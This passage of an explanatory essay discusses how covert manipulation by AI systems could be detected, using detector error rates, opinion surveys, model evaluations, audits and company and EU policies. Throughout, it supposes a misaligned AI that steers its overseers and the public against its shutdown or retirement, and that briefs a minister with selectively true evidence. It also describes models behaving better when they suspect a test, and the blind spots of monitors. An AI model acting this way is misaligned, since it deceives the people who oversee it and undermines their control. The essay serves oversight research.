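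A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 903 of the 950 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so 90 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But two detectors trained on similar examples will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Searching where harmful conversations are more common would also help. If an AI wanted to avoid retirement, it would concentrate on the people who could retire it. Suppose that one in 20 of its conversations with them was harmful. Among 1,000 such conversations, the same detector would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than 80 per cent of its flags would be right. The flagged conversations would be few enough for a company to have people read them all. However, the employees would lose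 privacy and might start to discuss sensitive matters with the AI somewhere else.

### The population

Suppose an AI nudged millions of users towards the view that governments should never be able to order an AI's shutdown. No individual user could be sure that the AI was responsible, because people change their minds for many reasons. But its users as a group would drift towards that view, while people who used other systems would not.

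A large enough survey could detect this drift. If half the population held the view at first, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, which is roughly the effect of the eight-week covert experiment. Fewer than 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 21 points, the effect of one open conversation. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people would therefore almost certainly miss a slow, covert campaign, though it would detect a crude one.

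The groups may also have differed from the start. If young people preferred one chatbot and also trusted AI more, its users would hold different views even if it never influenced anybody. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose support for the view rises from 40 to 46 per cent among users of one system, and from 35 to 38 per cent among users of another. The first group's extra rise is 3 points:

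*(46 − 40) − (38 − 35) = 3*

A difference between the two groups is evidence of influence only if both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Young people might have been changing their minds faster anyway, perhaps because of a popular film. The company could rule this out by giving a new version of its model to a randomly chosen half of its users a month early, then surveying both halves. Companies already test new features this way, so the main extra cost would be the survey.

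Comparison groups will become harder to find as AI spreads. If nearly everybody uses systems from the same supplier, or if rival systems share the same hidden goal, all the groups' views will shift together and comparing them won't reveal the influence. People who don't use the AI may also pick up its views from friends who do, which would make the groups more alike even as the influence grew. Researchers could keep some basis for comparison by starting to survey people now, before there is any influence to detect.

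An AI's advice may be easier to measure than its effect on people's opinions. Auditors could create thousands of imaginary users, ask several systems the same questions as those users, and check whether one system's answers consistently favor its own interests. This wouldn't catch an AI that slanted its answers only for people who controlled its future, unless the auditors could pose convincingly as those people. Opinion surveys would miss this too, because a change of mind among three officials wouldn't show up in the results.

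### The model

Researchers can also test a model before it is released. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, whether or not they succeeded. The researchers instructed ten models to argue for 600 statements, including 100 about undermining human control of AI, on topics ranging from harmless opinions about food to mass murder. Another model played a user who disagreed, so the researchers could test topics that would be unethical to try on real people.

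Nearly all the models attempted persuasion in every category, though less often on the most clearly harmful topics. Only the Claude models refused some requests to argue for undermining human control.

Newer models gave very mixed results. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics less than 10 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, though its predecessor had done so only 35 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also fell from about 90 per cent when it was set to reason briefly before answering to 25 per cent when it was set to reason at length, so a test on one setting could be a very poor guide to its behaviour on another.

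GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were much less strict about human control of AI, refusing only 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for undermining it or for conspiracy theories. Some of this leniency may be reasonable, because people can legitimately debate how much freedom an AI should have. But these tests mainly measure obedience. A misaligned AI wouldn't need anyone to tell it to persuade people, and it might refuse every such request from a stranger while pursuing its own aims.

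*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a hidden goal. Researchers from Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read one-sided information cards, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In the other, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

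In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the covert goal. The extra tactics made no significant difference to people's views on policy. Both versions changed people's minds at similar rates, and more often than the cards did.

People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other people. These correlations don't show causation, since the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. Even so, a monitor that counted manipulative tactics might flag an AI that was failing to influence people and miss one that was succeeding.

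The results also varied by subject and country. The model had the most influence on investment choices and the least on health. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States. A model that seems harmless in one setting may therefore be influential in another. None of these experiments involved the engineers or officials whose cooperation would be most useful to a misaligned AI.

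Small tests can also be falsely reassuring. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but that there was no evidence it succeeded more often. Yet the odds that it would change someone's belief had roughly doubled on average. Google had tested too few people to tell whether this was due to chance, so the test did not rule out a large increase.

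The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore becoming weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### True advice that the user welcomes

The hardest influence to detect would be advice that is true, selective and welcome. Suppose a minister asks the AI that runs the tax system whether it should keep doing so. There are ten good studies of its performance, five favourable and five critical. The AI accurately summarises the five favourable studies and only the mildest critical one. The minister is grateful for the clear briefing and renews the contract.

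The minister has noticed nothing and would give the conversation a high rating. A fact-checker would find every sentence true, and a classifier would find no flattery or appeals to guilt or fear. The AI might have written a balanced briefing if it had suspected a test. Even someone who knew about the missing studies couldn't be sure the AI had left them out on purpose, because every summary leaves something out.

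A pattern of omissions would be more revealing than a single one. Reviewers could take ten past briefings on decisions in which the AI had something to gain, and have the evidence gathered again by people who hadn't used the AI. They would then record whether each briefing's omission helped or hurt the AI's interests. If each omission were equally likely to help or hurt, at least nine of the ten would help the AI only about 1 per cent of the time (11 of the 1,024 possible sequences). Nine omissions in the AI's favour would justify an investigation, though there might be an innocent explanation, such as a tendency to leave out older studies that happened to be more critical.

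This method needs many decisions, and the AI may need only one. It also depends on reviewers who are independent of the AI.

Organisations could also detect influence without reading any briefings. Herdagdelen and colleagues could measure their AI agent's influence on analysts because a coin flip had decided which options it favoured. A ministry could similarly assign each routine file at random to one of two suppliers' AIs. If officials who used one system kept making decisions that benefited its supplier or gave that AI more power, the ministry would know that something was wrong, even if every official felt free to disagree. The ministry would need hundreds of files, however, and few ministries make hundreds of decisions about who controls an AI.

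For those rare decisions, watching what people do is probably safer than judging why they did it. An organisation can list the actions that would give an AI more access, make it harder to switch off or weaken its supervision. It can require a review of every such action, however convincing the reasons for it. This avoids most of the false alarms, because these actions are much rarer than conversations and easier to recognise. The method would fail if the AI reached its goal through steps that nobody had thought to list.

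### Who has to look

AI companies hold most of the evidence, since outsiders can't read private conversations or decide which users get a new model first. The companies' own policies partly determine what they must look for.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says the research is at an early stage. Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning is more convincing for a mass campaign than for a single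 deception of a well-placed official.

Google also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a person uses the model to harm others. It requires safeguards against misuse when it releases a model to the public, but not when its own staff use one. A misaligned AI might do the most damage by influencing those staff. Another part of the framework covers models that could evade oversight and undermine human control, including risky internal use. But it defines them by their awareness of their situation and their ability to avoid basic oversight, and doesn't mention their power to influence people. An AI that could win over its supervisors without hiding from them might not clearly meet either definition.

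In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe dangers from new models. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through other rules, such as a ban on using its models for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Those measures target customers who want to manipulate people, and would do little about a model that did so for its own purposes. xAI tests for manipulation, which its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

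European law offers some protection that doesn't depend on companies' choices. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only where the distortion causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Regulators would struggle to apply it to the minister's briefing, because every sentence in the briefing was true and the harm might not appear for years.

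The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fits the problem better. Companies that sign it must assess their most capable models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, explicitly including attempts to influence important decision-makers as well as large populations. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it and so has agreed to assess manipulation in Europe, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. The companies still do much of the testing themselves, and testing whether a model *can* manipulate people doesn't show whether it is already doing so.
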